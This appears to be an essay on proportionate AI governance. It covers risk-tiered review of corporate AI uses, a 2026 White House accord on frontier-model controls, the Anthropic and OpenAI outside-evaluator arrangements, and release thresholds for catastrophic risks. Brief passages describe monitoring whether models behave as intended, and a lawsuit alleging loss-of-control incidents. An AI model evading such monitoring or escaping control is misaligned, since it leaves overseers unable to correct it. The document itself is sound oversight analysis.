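Tiers also save time. Suppose the airline's employees propose 100 new uses of AI a year and its reviewers have 1,000 hours. If every use gets the same review, each gets ten hours. If 80 are low-risk, 15 medium and five high, the reviewers could instead spend one hour on each low-risk use, 20 on each medium one and 120 on each high-risk one, for a total of 980 hours. The high-risk uses would get 12 times as much review time, and the low-risk ones could start almost immediately.

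Faster approval may also lead teams to disclose hidden uses. Some teams in the Amazon Web Services interviews had stopped asking for approval because it took too long. Such teams would have much less reason to avoid a one-hour review.

In a later article, BCG recommends the same approach, which it calls risk-differentiated review. A company using it puts low-risk uses through a streamlined process and concentrates its time, expertise and safeguards on systems that pose greater ethical, operational or societal risks. The recommendation is reasonable, but the article is not evidence that the approach works, because BCG sells advice on AI and reports no measured results from companies that use it.

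Matching controls to risk could fail if a company labels a payment agent "high risk" and then does nothing more about it. BCG's survey of 1,221 respondents suggests this could happen. Between 2022 and 2025, the share whose organisations were implementing responsible AI rose from 52 to 85 per cent, but the share with fully mature programmes rose only from 16 to 25 per cent. Policies and training had spread quickly, while testing was often underdeveloped or missing.

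A company could measure the benefit of tiered review by sending a random half of its low-risk proposals through the short review and the rest through the old one. After a year, it could compare waiting times, the number of incidents and how many teams started without approval.

### How tiers can fail

A manager who wants to launch quickly has an incentive to put an AI use in too low a risk tier. If the airline's payment agent were put in the lowest tier, the airline would save €300,000 on controls but add €1.2 million of expected harm. US agencies had a similar incentive when they could avoid the minimum practices by reclassifying a use as not high-impact.

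Someone outside the manager's team can recheck the tiers of a random sample of uses. If 10 of 100 low-tier uses belong in a higher tier, checking 20 gives about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Assurance reviews find problems often enough that such checks would probably be worthwhile, but they do little to deter individual managers. A manager who saves six weeks by choosing the lower tier, and has a one-in-five chance of being checked, still comes out ahead on average unless getting caught sets them back more than 30 weeks. Simple rules that leave less to judgement should work better, such as one that keeps any system able to move money or reject a person out of the lowest tier.

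Small harms can also add up. If the airline had 200 low-risk uses that each did €10,000 of harm a year, the total would be €2 million, more than the harm from an uncontrolled payment agent. None of the 200 would justify €100,000 of controls on its own, but a shared control at that price, such as one filter for all of them, would prevent €1 million of harm a year if it halved the total. To calculate that total, the airline needs a list of everything it runs, and BCG advises starting with an inventory of AI systems.

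Uses that share a model can all fail at once. If the supplier's next update makes the model worse at arithmetic, all 200 uses might produce wrong figures on the same morning. The airline can reduce this risk by giving the shared model its own tier and trying each update on a few uses first.

An agent's permissions often grow after approval. An employee might raise the payment agent's daily limit to €500,000 for a busy week and forget to lower it. The possible loss would then be ten times as large, while the paperwork still described the old system. The airline can make the approval expire after six months and set the payment software to block any limit increase without a new review.

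Reviewers also have to look at how agents work together. One agent that updates suppliers' bank details and another that pays invoices might each seem acceptable, but together they let a fraudster change an account number and get paid with no employee involved. Companies have long separated these two jobs when people do them, and can do the same with agents.

The hardest problem is that a company may count only its own losses when it assigns tiers. It would then probably put software that ranks job applicants in the lowest tier, although counting the applicants' losses would put it much higher. The EU's AI Act and the US rules for federal agencies address this by basing the strict tier on effects on people. Without such a rule, tiers can help a company spend its safety budget well, but they won't raise that budget to the level society needs.

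### The White House accord

Developers have a voluntary middle ground of their own. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which applies to companies that build and deploy the most advanced models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of control:

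- The company monitors its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for hacking that nobody intended.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from both the internal team and the outsiders.

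Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the agreement creates no legal duty, penalty, supervising agency or certification, and leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Its coverage is also incomplete, since Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

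The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it much harder to judge the standards, which each company could meet by setting them low.

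Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced outside evaluators, on quite different terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | Six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, with SecureBio and Accenture working separately | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Subject | METR assesses models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Each assessor has an agreed question, mostly about whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards would catch them if they didn't |
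| Access | METR's is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records, with limits on which employees assessors can speak to |
| Publication | METR needs no prior approval, and redactions are limited | Assessors publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

The details of Anthropic's arrangement come from the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The arrangement's main weakness is its small scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. A small team can still test a few important claims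 thoroughly, provided it chooses those claims itself.

OpenAI's arrangement has drawn more criticism. In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who knows about a skipped test may keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

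The terms have some force. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But thezvi also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This matters because a company with an excellent monitoring system can still launch a model before anyone has read the alerts.

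OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees who worked closely with outside evaluators, apparently over how they shared information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and the three former employees have a grievance, so neither view is neutral. But even justified dismissals could make the remaining staff more cautious with outside evaluators.

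It is hard to say how much of this the accord caused. Anthropic and Altman had both promised outside evaluators on 12 September, more than two weeks before the signing. OpenAI later described its assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But California sued the company in the same week, alleging that 80 incidents showed a loss of control. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI would be a better test, because they don't appear to have announced comparable arrangements by early December. If all four hire auditors with real access by the deadline, the accord will probably have contributed.

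The accord could also be a step towards binding rules, since its text allows its measures to become law later. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced the task force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Until binding rules exist, a signatory that falls behind its competitors can weaken its controls without penalty.

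### When one failure could be catastrophic

Matching controls to risk requires a rough estimate of the expected harm. An organisation can make one for a refund chatbot, which gives thousands of answers a week, but not for a disaster that has never happened. If a failure would do €1 trillion of damage, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 means an expected loss of €100 million a year, while 1 in a million means €1 million. A developer with a few years of experience can't tell from its own record which figure is closer, so it could justify either a large safety programme or a very small one as proportionate.

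The controls for ordinary uses also depend on learning from mistakes. The airline finds wrong answers in a monthly sample, corrects them and compensates passengers. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, monitoring might show what went wrong, but the developer couldn't undo the harm.

For such risks, a developer can instead set a threshold by deciding in advance which dangerous abilities would be unacceptable without particular safeguards. It then doesn't release or continue training a model with those abilities until an outside evaluator confirms that the safeguards work. Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause was such a rule. With a threshold, the developer doesn't have to estimate a tiny probability, and the rule is harder to relax under pressure than a general promise to be careful.

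A threshold also has drawbacks. It could delay a useful model for months because of a danger that turns out not to exist, and a developer that stops alone may lose customers. Evaluators can also miss a dangerous ability. These are good reasons to set few thresholds and to make them bind every leading developer, but they don't make proportionate controls adequate for a harm that nobody can estimate or reverse. Signatories to the accord are supposed to fix the problems they find, but none of its four layers includes a threshold for stopping a model's training or release.

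Most deployers will never run a system that could cause a disaster on this scale, and those that might can often remove the possibility. An electricity company can let an agent read data from the grid and recommend changes without giving it any way to switch off a power line. If that separation is secure, the worst failure is bad advice that an engineer can reject, and ordinary tiers are enough. A developer can't separate out the danger in this way when it comes from information in the model, because anyone who gets an unprotected copy gets that information too.
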